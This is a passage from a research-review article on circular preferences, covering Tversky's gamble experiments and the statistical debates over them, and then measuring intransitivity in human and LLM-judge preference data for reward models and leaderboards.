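| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
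| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the table raises the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowers the prize by 25 cents. The students saw each chance drawn as a slice of a wheel, on which 1/24 is only 15 degrees.

Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Suppose someone ignores any difference of 2/24 or less:

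- A and B differ by 1/24, so they pick A for its prize.
- B and D differ by 2/24, so they pick B for its prize.
- A and D differ by 3/24, so they pick D for its better chance.

The result is a cycle of A over B, B over D and D over A. Someone who ignores only differences of 1/24 would cycle on three neighbouring gambles, such as A, B and C. For someone who ignores differences of up to 3/24, every cycle would include both A and E. In each case, the person ignores differences that seem too small to matter, but together they are large enough to reverse the preference.

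Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, describe how Tversky chose the participants. Eighteen students took a pretest, and Tversky kept the eight who usually took the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours but the better chance when choosing between A and E. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose from every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in, and played one of their chosen gambles for money after each session. By Tversky's test, five of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, which forbids cycles in a person's majority choices. Three people showed the pattern especially clearly:

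| Participant | A over B | B over C | C over D | D over E | E over A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 410% |
| 3 | 75% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 75% | 425% |
| 6 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 75% | 80% | 425% |

Because of the pretest, the result is better described as five people out of 18 than five out of eight. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistics, and with their correction only one of the eight participants showed a significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. Ranyard and colleagues have since used a more accurate test and found three significant violations.

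### Rankings that change from moment to moment

Regenwetter and colleagues have a more basic objection. Someone whose ranking is transitive on every occasion but changes between occasions can still violate weak stochastic transitivity, as the adviser who always chose the nearest meeting place did. They therefore test whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. Any ranking of three options agrees with at least one and at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. If a person follows some ranking every time, the choice rates must satisfy

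1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The adviser's three rates of 2/3 add up to exactly 2, so they pass this mixture test, but they fail Tversky's test because all three are above one half.

The reverse can also happen. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These majorities are transitive, so the adviser passes Tversky's test. But the adviser chooses C over A 30% of the time, so the total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. This adviser can't always be choosing the nearest place, wherever the classes are.

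A ranking can agree with at most four of the five preferences in a five-option cycle, so the totals in the table above should not exceed 400%. All three totals do, but with only 20 choices per pair, chance could produce a small excess. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one limit of this kind. The violation was clearly significant for participant 3 (p = 0.01), borderline for participant 6 (p = 0.05), and well within chance for participant 1 (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues count only one violation as significant and suggest that it might also be due to chance, because Tversky had selected the people most likely to cycle.

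Later work makes that harder to believe. Ranyard and colleagues report that Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, one of Regenwetter's co-authors, reanalysed the same data with Bayesian methods in 2014. They found strong evidence against the mixture of transitive rankings for the three people in the table, including participant 1.

Regenwetter and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 18 students and no pretest. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes to between $22.40 and $28.00. In another, every gamble paid $8.80 on average, to make the choices harder. The third offered goods such as sandwiches, coffees and film rentals. Only two of the 54 sets of choices violated the limits significantly, fewer than expected by chance.

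However, both violations came from the same person, in the two sets with cash prizes, and each had a p-value below 0.01. That is unlikely to be luck, so one of the 18 people was probably a real exception. The goods produced no significant violations.

### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that Tversky's test is unreliable but thinks the mixture test has the same fault, because both look only at how often a person chooses each option. Very different preferences can produce the same rates:

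- One person follows the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often.
- Another person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time, and has the opposite cycle the rest of the time.

Two people can both choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time, and so pass the mixture test, even if one person's choices are transitive on every pass through the three pairs and the other's never are. A researcher can tell them apart only by looking at which choices each person made on the same pass.

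The mixture test can also indicate a violation where there is none, because it doesn't allow for mistakes. In a later paper, Birnbaum considers someone with transitive preferences who always ranks X above Y above Z, but who mistakenly picks the lower-ranked option in 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. This person chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time, and Z over X 30% of the time, the same rates as the second adviser.

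Birnbaum's alternative is to ask each question twice in a short session. The method assumes that a person's true preferences can change between sessions but not within one, so if the two answers differ, one of them must be an error. The earlier formula for repeated labels then converts the share of repeated answers that disagree into an error rate.

Suppose a person makes errors 10% of the time. If they have a true cycle, the probability that they give it in both rounds of questions is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If they have a fixed ranking, giving a particular cycle twice requires the same error in both rounds and no others, which has a probability of at most 0.9⁴ × 0.1², or 0.7%. Repeated cycles within a session are therefore strong evidence of a circular preference. Birnbaum fits a model with a separate error rate for each pair and a probability for each of the eight possible preference patterns, then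 checks whether the model fits significantly worse when the two cyclic patterns have zero probability.

Birnbaum also questions whether Regenwetter's participants made each choice independently, as the statistical analysis requires. For 15 of the 18, choices made closer together in time tended to be more alike. This suggests that people's preferences drift instead of changing at random from one question to the next.

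Participant 4 in that experiment shows that choice rates can hide repeated intransitive choices. With the updated version of Tversky's gambles, this person chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over A 80%. These rates total 335%, above the 300% maximum that transitive rankings allow, yet the mixture test did not find a significant violation (p = 0.09). Birnbaum found that the person made all four of these choices in 12 of the 20 rounds. If a new ranking governed each choice independently, the chance of that would be 0.8%, though such a cycle could have appeared in any of five sets of four gambles.

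Even so, Birnbaum thinks there is very little evidence for the cycles Tversky described. In a 2007 study, Birnbaum and Gutierrez asked 327 people to choose between gambles like Tversky's, with prizes 100 times larger. They analysed three of the gambles for circular preferences and estimated that only 1% of people truly had one. Among the 183 most consistent people, 141 gave the same transitive ranking and 17 gave its reverse. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several newer studies also did not replicate Tversky's pattern, and that few individuals followed the rule of ignoring small differences.

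### Gambles with three prizes

Other gambles have produced more cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed the three-prize gambles described earlier, in which X is more likely than not to beat Y, Y to beat Z, and Z to beat X. They asked 100 people to choose between each pair of gambles in 11 such triples, then rank the gambles, then make the choices again.

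Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of cycles in three triples:

| X | Y | Z | People who gave the same cycle twice | Estimated share with this circular preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 3 | 10 | 27, 5, 5 | 26 of 100 | 51% |
| 9, 9, 3 | 6 | 16, 4, 4 | 12 of 100 | 34% |
| 14, 14, 2 | 8 | 21, 6, 6 | 17 of 100 | 38% |

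The average estimate across all 11 triples was 18%. The 51% estimate is doubtful because the model fits that triple badly and also estimates that 37% of people hold the opposite cycle, although nobody's choices formed that cycle twice. The model fits the other two triples well.

The people in this table preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Always taking the gamble more likely to pay the higher prize would produce the opposite cycle, which nobody gave twice on these three triples. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replies that the reanalysis generally supports the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna had taken no position on the direction of any cycles.

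Birnbaum thinks the direction fits regret theory better. In this theory, people compare what they would get with what they would have got from the other gamble, and large differences count for more than their size alone would suggest. Suppose the same draw decides both gambles, and someone chooses the gamble that wins by the largest ratio:

- Y beats X, because 10 instead of 3 is a bigger ratio than 15 instead of 10.
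- Z beats Y, because 27 instead of 10 is a bigger ratio than 10 instead of 5.
- X beats Z, because 15 instead of 5 is a bigger ratio than 27 instead of 15.

This is cruder than regret theory, which adds up all the differences, but it produces the same cycle.

The ranking task may have reduced the number of cycles. On the first triple in the table, 59 people gave this cycle before ranking the gambles and 39 gave it afterward. A ranking can't be circular, so making one may have led some people to notice the conflict in their choices and resolve it. If so, their cycles were not very stable.

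Two rounds of choices can't show how stable a person's cycle is, so Birnbaum repeated four of the triples with 24 students in 2020. Each student made every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, all within about two hours. Birnbaum excluded two students who seemed to answer at random. Of the remaining 22, seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least some of the time, but only a few cycled for long periods:

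- One student had the same cycle about 95% of the time, on all four triples. This was the only person whose choices fitted the rule of taking the gamble more likely to pay the higher prize.
- Another gave the same cycle on 110 of 120 occasions for two of the triples, but gave a transitive ranking on 113 of 120 occasions for the other two.
- A third gave mostly transitive answers in the early sessions, then gave the same cycle without a single exception in the last eight.
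- The other four had the opposite cycle, for an estimated 8% to 33% of the time.

The most common pattern was transitive for 20 of the 22 students, and it was usually a preference for the gamble whose prizes varied least. Three of the seven students who cycled passed the mixture test perfectly, including the third student in the list, whose cycles are obvious from reading the choices in order.

The direction of the cycles also changed between studies. Birnbaum had estimated that on one triple, 51% of Butler and Pogrebna's participants cycled in the direction that fits regret. In the new experiment, the figure for that triple was 2%. The new participants were students in the United States choosing in dollars instead of pounds, but that hardly seems enough to explain such a large difference. Cycles on these gambles occur, but nobody can yet predict their direction.

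### Weighing differences between options

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, returned to Tversky's gambles with a different explanation. Tversky's rule has an abrupt limit below which people ignore differences in the chance of winning. Ranyard and colleagues suggest that people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, and that the balance shifts gradually as the gambles get further apart. For Tversky's participant 1, their fitted model is

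log-odds of taking the larger prize = 2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps between the gambles).

| Steps between the gambles | Predicted share taking the larger prize | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

A Bradley–Terry model can't fit this pattern. If A scored higher than B, B higher than C, and so on, the score gaps would add up, and the person would take the larger prize even more often as the gambles got further apart.

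In the 2024 paper, Ranyard and colleagues compared the two explanations on Tversky's data and four replications. Of the 41 people whose choices strongly supported a model in which majority choices cycle, 31 were clearly better described by the gradual model and four by a model with an abrupt limit. The other six could have followed either.

They give these 41 as 35% of 116 participants, but the 116 include 26 people whom Tversky and Henry Montgomery dropped after a pretest. It seems fairer to count only the three studies that tested everyone. In those, the best-supported model predicted majority cycles for 31 of 77 people, or 40%. Some of these 31 could have had transitive rankings that changed over time. For 20 of the 77, or 26%, the best-fitting model also breaks the limits of the mixture test. A different statistical method lowers the counts from 31 and 20 to 24 and 11.

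The best evidence that this pattern is stable comes from using some of a person's choices to predict others. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober had 29 people choose between Tversky's gambles both with and without time pressure. Ranyard and colleagues used the choices made under time pressure to predict who would cycle without it. Eight of the ten people they expected to cycle did so, compared with three of the other 19. The same approach worked less well on Regenwetter's data, where two of the six people expected to cycle did so, as did two of the other 12.

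Birnbaum's objection still applies, because all these models use choice rates and leave out which choices people made together. Tests that include this information have found far fewer cycles on similar gambles. Estimates of how many people have circular preferences on Tversky's gambles therefore range from about 1% to 40%, and much of the disagreement is about what should count as a cycle. On Butler and Pogrebna's gambles, even Birnbaum's method finds circular preferences in a substantial minority of people. Very few people cycle almost every time, and most of the cycles occur on gambles from researchers who were looking for cycles.

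### Whether a stable cycle would be a mistake

People can make the same mistake every time. Two of the most consistent students in Birnbaum's experiment always chose a gamble paying 10, 10 or 7 over one paying 12, 12 or 8, though the second pays more whichever marble is drawn. They probably picked whichever gamble varied less and didn't notice that the other always paid more. Birnbaum suspects that Tversky's cycles, if real, also arose because people missed a difference, since two wheels that differ by a small slice can look the same. Someone who realised they had missed such a difference would presumably want to correct their choices.

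The money pump is the best-known argument that circular preferences are irrational even when people know all the facts. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a dollar, and starts with C. A trader offers them B in exchange for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, then C for A and a dollar. The person accepts each offer and ends up with C again, three dollars poorer.

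The main reply, which the philosopher Frederic Schick made in 1986, is that a person who sees what is coming can refuse. If they know the trader's plan, they can work backwards:

1. If they have A at the end, they will pay to swap it for C.
2. Paying to swap B for A therefore really means ending up with C. They prefer B to C, so they will refuse and keep B.
3. Paying a dollar to swap C for B is then a good trade, so they accept it and stop there.

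They pay one dollar and get something they prefer to what they had.

But in 2020, Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz described a money pump that works even on people who look ahead. Suppose a person starts with A, and a trader offers to go away for a dollar. If they refuse, the trader will offer to swap A for B, and if they refuse that too, to swap A for C. They know they would accept C at the end, since they prefer it to A. They would therefore take B when the trader offers it, since they prefer B to C. They prefer A to B by more than a dollar, so they pay the trader to go away. They could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

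They could still escape by deciding in advance to refuse every trade and sticking to it, but they would then have to turn down C at the end even though they prefer it to A. The argument is therefore a good reason to be uneasy about circular preferences that guide a series of choices. It applies less to someone who only reports which of two texts they like better, since nobody is offering them trades.

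The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that cycles might not be mistakes, because what matters can depend on which options we compare. The usual examples involve a long series of small steps. Two years of severe pain seem worse than one year of slightly more severe pain, and four years of slightly milder pain seem worse again. After enough steps, the pain is only a mild ache lasting an enormous time, and many people think the original year of agony is worse. Tversky's gambles have the same structure. Duration decides each small step, as the prize did in the gambles, but intensity decides the comparison between the first and last options.

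Bosco (2020), in *Defending the transitivity of “better than” in the face of axiological relativity*, answers that "better than" must keep one meaning throughout the cycle. Temkin compares it to "larger than" for people, where a person might count as larger by being either taller or heavier, so two people can each be larger than the other. Bosco thinks such a concept is either incoherent or two relations, taller and heavier, each of which is transitive. Similarly, someone who prefers A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its tone hasn't yet used any one standard that would put A ahead of C.

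Bosco also points out that we can use different evidence for different pairs without changing the relation. For example, we might compare the volumes of two square prisms of equal height by their base edges, of two objects made of the same material by their weights, and of two other objects by the water they displace. All three methods tell us which object has the greater volume, and that relation is transitive.

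This example shows that changing the relevant factors isn't enough to create a cycle. But the example has no cycle because every object has a volume before anyone compares it with anything else, and Temkin disputes that goodness is like this. Bosco starts from the view that A is better than B when A's level of goodness is higher, which already gives each option a place in an order.

Bosco's argument is also about what is better, and people can prefer things that aren't better. Even if the two halves of a cycle use different standards, the person still picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Separating the standards is still useful, because we can then ask the person which one matters more when they conflict. If they can answer, the cycle was probably an unfinished judgement. If they still endorse all three choices, describing the standards more precisely won't produce a ranking.

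### From gambles to text

It is unclear how far these findings apply to judgements of chatbot answers. Each gamble in these experiments has a few numbers, which people can compare one at a time. Tversky attributes the cycles to that kind of comparison, as do Ranyard and colleagues. An answer has no such numbers, and a labeller may form one overall impression of it, which would favour a consistent ranking. Instructions to compare the answers on accuracy, then tone, then length would make the task more like choosing between gambles.

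In a second experiment, Tversky asked people to make hypothetical choices between job applicants who differed in intelligence, emotional stability and social skill. This was the closest he came to studying judgements of text, though applicants described by three traits are much simpler than a page of prose. Some people's choices again appeared intransitive, but Tversky collected only three choices per pair, too few for Regenwetter and colleagues to test with their method.

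Cycles like Tversky's also need a particular set of options, in which one quality gets slightly better at each step while another gets slightly worse. An example could be five drafts of an email, each slightly shorter and slightly less complete than the last. A labeller might prefer the more complete draft in every neighbouring pair but prefer the shortest draft to the longest. Chatbot answers will rarely form such a series, and one will often be better in every respect that matters. They can also be wrong, whereas Tversky's pairs of gambles had no correct choice.

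Circular preferences in a few individuals may also have no visible effect on the pooled comparisons that a reward model learns from. Suppose a share s of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a share t have the opposite cycle, and everyone else has a transitive ranking. Leaving errors aside, the shares preferring A to B, B to C and C to A add up to at most

3s + 2(1 − s − t) = 2 + s − 2t.

Three majorities of 70%, which add up to 2.1, would therefore require at least 10% of people to cycle in the same direction. Three majorities of 80% would require at least 40%. In Birnbaum's experiment with 22 students, about 9% of preferences cycled in one direction and 5% in the other, so the total could be no higher than 1.99. The pooled shares would have been consistent with everyone being transitive.

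One of Butler and Pogrebna's triples gives the opposite result. Gamble X paid 14, 14 or 2, Y paid a certain 8, and Z paid 21, 6 or 6. Birnbaum's estimates imply that 76% of people truly preferred Y to X, 78% preferred Z to Y, and 65% preferred X to Z. These shares add up to 2.19, which is more than any mixture of transitive rankings could produce. So individual cycles can create a majority cycle that a single score per option can't reproduce, but only when many people cycle in the same direction on the same options.

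## How common cycles are in AI preference data and what causes them

Most of the known cycles come from gambles that researchers devised while looking for cycles. Chatbot answers aren't written with that aim, so cycles among them could be much rarer. Most preference datasets can't show whether they are, because a cycle can appear only where judges have compared at least three answers to the same prompt with each other, and many datasets have only two answers per prompt.

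### Which human datasets could show a cycle

A preference cycle involves at least three answers, and detecting one among three answers requires comparisons of all three pairs (A with B, B with C, and C with A). The judges also have to make each comparison separately, because a ranking or a set of ratings already puts the answers in order. To detect a cycle in one person's preferences, that person has to judge all three pairs.

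The SHP-2 dataset can't contain cycles, whatever its readers thought, because of how it defines a preference. It has 4.8 million answers to about 900,000 prompts, or roughly five per prompt. The answers are comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A appeared later but still has a higher score from readers' votes. If A beats B and B beats C under this rule, then A is both later and higher-scoring than C, so A must beat C.

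This affects *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), one of the largest public collections. It combines SHP-2 with two smaller sources to get 1.3 million human preferences about long answers to 300,000 questions. The smaller sources can supply at most about a fifth of those questions, so most of the human labels could never have formed a cycle.

| Dataset | Answers per prompt | How people expressed a preference | Could it show a cycle? |
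|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 2 | A user's vote between two chatbots | No |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2 | Separate comparisons | No |
| SHP-2 | About 5 | Readers' votes on each comment | No |
| MT-Bench human votes | 6 | Separate comparisons | Yes |

MT-Bench is the best candidate for a count of cycles. People compared answers from six chatbots to 80 prompts, each with a follow-up question, which makes 2,400 possible pairs of answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts 3,355 votes on 1,814 of these pairs. If the missing pairs are spread evenly, about 1,400 of the 3,200 possible triples have votes on all three pairs. That would be enough for a rough count of cycles in the pooled votes, but with an average of fewer than two votes per pair, many majorities would be one person's vote. The data also record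 who cast each vote, so someone could look for triples in which one person judged all three pairs.

No one appears to have published a count of how often a single person's comparisons of chatbot answers form a cycle. Wang and colleagues mention a related gap, the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The cyclic datasets used to test general preference models don't fill this gap, because researchers built those cycles themselves from ratings on different criteria.

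A developer could also look for cycles across prompts. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, write that cycles typically appear as inconsistent labels over similar prompts and answers. The developer could then find cycles even with two answers per prompt, but the count would depend on which prompts and answers they treated as similar.

### Measured rates for language models

Language models are cheap enough to judge every pair, so nearly all the measured rates are for LLM judges.

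| Judge | Answers compared | Unit | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human annotators** | | | | |
| One person judging all three pairs | Chatbot answers | Triples | No known count | – |
| **LLM judges** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | Long answers to questions | Triples (total not stated) | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers to questions | Triples (total not stated) | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
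| Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers to questions | Triples (total not stated) | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B | UltraFeedback | Samples of three answers | 7.6% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | Samples of three answers | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, pairwise | MT-Bench | Triples | 0.3–2.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise | MT-Bench | Triples | 2.3–23.4% | Wang and colleagues |
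| GPT-4o | Nectar | Triples | 2.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Five models | RewardBench 2 | Prompts with four answers | 5–9% | TCR experiments |
| GPT-4o | Programming problems | Prompts with ten answers | 64% | Hu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Maths problems | Prompts with ten answers | 38% | Hu and colleagues |

Cycle rates depend heavily on whether they count prompts or triples. Ten answers contain 120 triples, and a single cycle among them is enough for the prompt to count as cyclic. GPT-4o's 64% rate on programming problems could therefore mean that as few as 0.5% of triples were cyclic. Each prompt in Nectar has seven answers, which make 35 triples. If the 2.0% of triples that are intransitive were spread at random, about half the prompts would contain at least one.

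The definitions also differ. Jahan and colleagues count strict cycles. Tripathi and colleagues count every case where A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C, which includes a tie between A and C. Wang and colleagues also count cases where A beats B, B ties with C, and A doesn't beat C.

Jahan and colleagues set some triples aside as untestable, such as one where B beats both A and C, so no result between A and C could complete a cycle. Leaving these triples out raises the cycle rate. If they left out only triples of this kind, 15.3% of the remaining triples would be about 11% of all triples.

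Their three judges each agreed with the human labels between 68% and 69% of the time, although Gemini produced cycles more than three times as often as GPT-4o. If the other 31% to 32% of their judgments had been independent errors, more than 21% of triples would have been cycles. Much of their disagreement with people therefore probably followed consistent patterns, as in the TCR experiments. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini both favoured longer answers.

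### How the judging method changes the rate

The same model can produce very different rates depending on how researchers turn its output into a verdict. Wang and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders, because LLM judges are often sensitive to which answer comes first. They then combined the two results in different ways. The ranges below cover judging with and without a written explanation first:

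| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Take a verdict for each order, and call it a tie if they conflict | 2.2–2.6% | 21.8–23.4% |
| Average the probabilities from both orders, then pick a winner | 0.3–0.7% | 2.3–4.0% |
| Score each answer alone, then ask which is likelier to get the higher score | 0.2–0.6% | 0–0.1% |

The first two rows use the same model and the same answers. Most of the intransitive triples in Llama's 23.4% therefore came from the way its verdicts were combined, not from circular preferences. The cause was probably ties between answers that Llama judged differently depending on which came first.

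The third method uses the full distribution of scores the judge might give each answer. Comparing these distributions can produce a cycle, as with the three-prize gambles, but it almost never did.

Jahan and colleagues' results also suggest that the order of the answers contributes to cycles. Swapping the two answers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama, the judges with the most cycles, and hardly affected GPT-4o. Order effects would produce this pattern, but three judges are too few to establish it.

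A model's judgements can become more accurate without producing fewer cycles. With the first method, prompting Llama-3.1-8B to give an explanation before choosing raised its accuracy on MT-Bench from 63.0% to 76.2%, while its intransitivity rose slightly, from 21.8% to 23.4%.

Asking judges to rank answers removes the cycles but not the instability that can cause them. Tripathi and colleagues gave Llama 3 judges three answers at a time, then replaced one and checked whether the preference between the other two reversed. It reversed in 7.1–10.5% of cases when the replaced answer came last and 13.5–17.0% when it came first. Neither set of rankings contains a cycle, so counting cycles would miss these reversals.

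### What cycles do to a leaderboard

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. This works only if the choice of baseline doesn't matter much. Suppose a judge prefers chatbot A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. With A as the baseline, C wins 67% of its comparisons and B wins 33%, so C comes first. A comes first if the baseline is B, and B comes first if the baseline is C.

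Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges in AlpacaEval have non-transitive preferences and that the rankings depend on the baseline. They instead used a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot faces every other, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. Ignoring ties, the Kendall figures mean that the share of chatbot pairs ordered differently in the two rankings fell from about 9% to 7%.

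The improvement is modest, and it comes from a method that gives each chatbot a single score, so it doesn't represent the cycles. The tournament helps because it stops one arbitrary opponent from deciding the order. A reward model does better for the same reason when labellers compare every pair equally often. Twenty chatbots would need 190 matchups instead of 19, so Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that reduces the number by choosing matchups as it goes along.

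This is good evidence that intransitive judgements can distort a ranking, but weaker evidence about what people prefer. Chatbot Arena also ranks the chatbots in a single order, so closer agreement with its ranking can't show whether users' preferences contain cycles.

### How many cycles human error should produce

Without a direct count of cycles in people's judgments, the best alternative is to estimate how many cycles their mistakes would cause. This requires having the same people judge the same pairs twice.

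In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%).

If errors are independent, the earlier formulas turn a disagreement rate of 32% into an error rate of 20% and cycles in 16% of triples, even if nobody has a circular preference. The same calculation works for weak and strong preferences separately:

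| First judgement | Same answer preferred after three days | Implied error rate | Expected share of cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 29% | 21% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 15% | 13% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 20% | 16% |

If the 75 judgements were independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which would put the expected share of cycles between 11% and 21%. The real uncertainty is larger, because only ten people made the judgements.

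Several things suggest that 16% is too high:

- **Ties.** Participants could answer "about the same", and a repeat judgement of that kind apparently counted as a disagreement. In the main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If 18% of the repeats were too, only about 17% of the remaining judgements were real reversals, and the expected share of cycles falls to about 9%.
- **Changes of mind.** Someone may sincerely prefer a different answer three days later. If their ranking is consistent within each sitting, these changes produce no cycles in comparisons made at one sitting.
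- **Uneven errors.** In the worked example with Bradley–Terry scores, repeated labels would disagree 31% of the time on average. That is almost the rate in this study, but only 11% of triples would form a cycle.

The study may, however, overstate how consistent people are. The researchers used a language model to pick the pairs whose answers differed most in substance, and people may be less consistent on ordinary pairs. Participants may also have remembered some of their first choices.

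An estimate of around 10% is therefore as defensible as 16%. Under either estimate, if someone later counts cycles within individual annotators and finds about 10%, that rate alone won't suggest that anyone has circular preferences. The study can't provide this count because it had only two answers per question.

Better labelling procedures should reduce the number of cycles caused by error. Liu and colleagues report that agreement rose from 81% to 93% on objective preferences, and from 76% to 84% on subjective ones, when people worked with language models and retrieved examples instead of alone. If these figures describe agreement between independent labels, the share of triples expected to form cycles through error falls from about 10% to 4% for objective preferences and from 12% to 8% for subjective ones.

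*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) recommends checking an annotator's consistency by looking for cycles, because showing the same item twice takes time. But the comparison that completes a triple also takes time. Errors make repeated labels disagree twice as often as they produce cycles, so repeats are better at exposing errors, though completing the triple provides information about a new pair.

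### Cycles from switching criteria

The same paper also considers annotators who produce a cycle by switching criteria, for example from grammar to fluency. It treats this as a fault in the annotation.

Switching between criteria can't explain most of the intransitivity that Tripathi and colleagues found in their judges. If switching caused most of it, asking about a single criterion should have removed most of it. When they asked the judges only about instruction following, intransitivity fell by about a fifth, from 10.8% to 8.5% for the smaller model and from 7.6% to 6.0% for the larger one. Some of that drop may have another cause, because instruction following could be easier to judge than overall quality.

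Combining several criteria by majority can also produce cycles, and Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found many in an evaluation of 23 language models on 57 exam subjects. They counted each measure as one vote. On formal logic, the result was:

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
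| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

These rankings rotate like the three voters' rankings in the Condorcet example, so the majorities form a cycle. A search over sets of three measures found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because 23 models make 1,771 triples and a subject needs only one cycle among them to count. If the measures ranked the models at random, about 98 triples per subject would cycle, or 5.6% of the total.

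Gordienko and colleagues also found that the rankings were single-peaked for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of such rankings, majority preferences can't form a cycle. The data are only an analogy for labelling, because nobody chose between answers, but they suggest that several criteria often aren't enough to produce a cycle.

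Hu and colleagues argue that most cycles in LLM judgements are noise, because removing them improved results on several tasks. But the improvement doesn't identify the cause of the cycles. Tasks such as choosing the best answer and ranking models require some kind of order, so removing cycles could help with them whether the cycles came from noise, several criteria or real preferences.

### Several rankings inside one language model

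A judge could also switch between complete rankings, like the adviser who always chose the nearest meeting place. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for this in seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They repeated each comparison with different wordings and in both orders.

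They first tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain the choices:

1. They ranked the items by average win rate.
2. For each triple in that order, they checked the stronger transitivity condition that Bradley–Terry and similar models imply, in which the outer win rate is at least as high as either neighbouring one. If the two neighbouring win rates are 80% and the outer one is 70%, the shortfall is 10 percentage points.
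3. They fitted a curve that predicts each win rate from the gap between the two items' averages. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls when the gap grows.
4. They simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and checked how often the average shortfall was as large as the real one.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, including when the wording and order stayed the same. The typical excess ranged from almost nothing to about nine percentage points. This test doesn't show how common cycles are, because a shortfall can occur without a cycle. For example, win rates of 80%, 80% and 70% are transitive.

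Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings:

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))].

Here πₖ is how often the model uses ranking k, rₖ gives the scores in that ranking, and αₖ is the chance that the model picks at random instead. To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city sizes.

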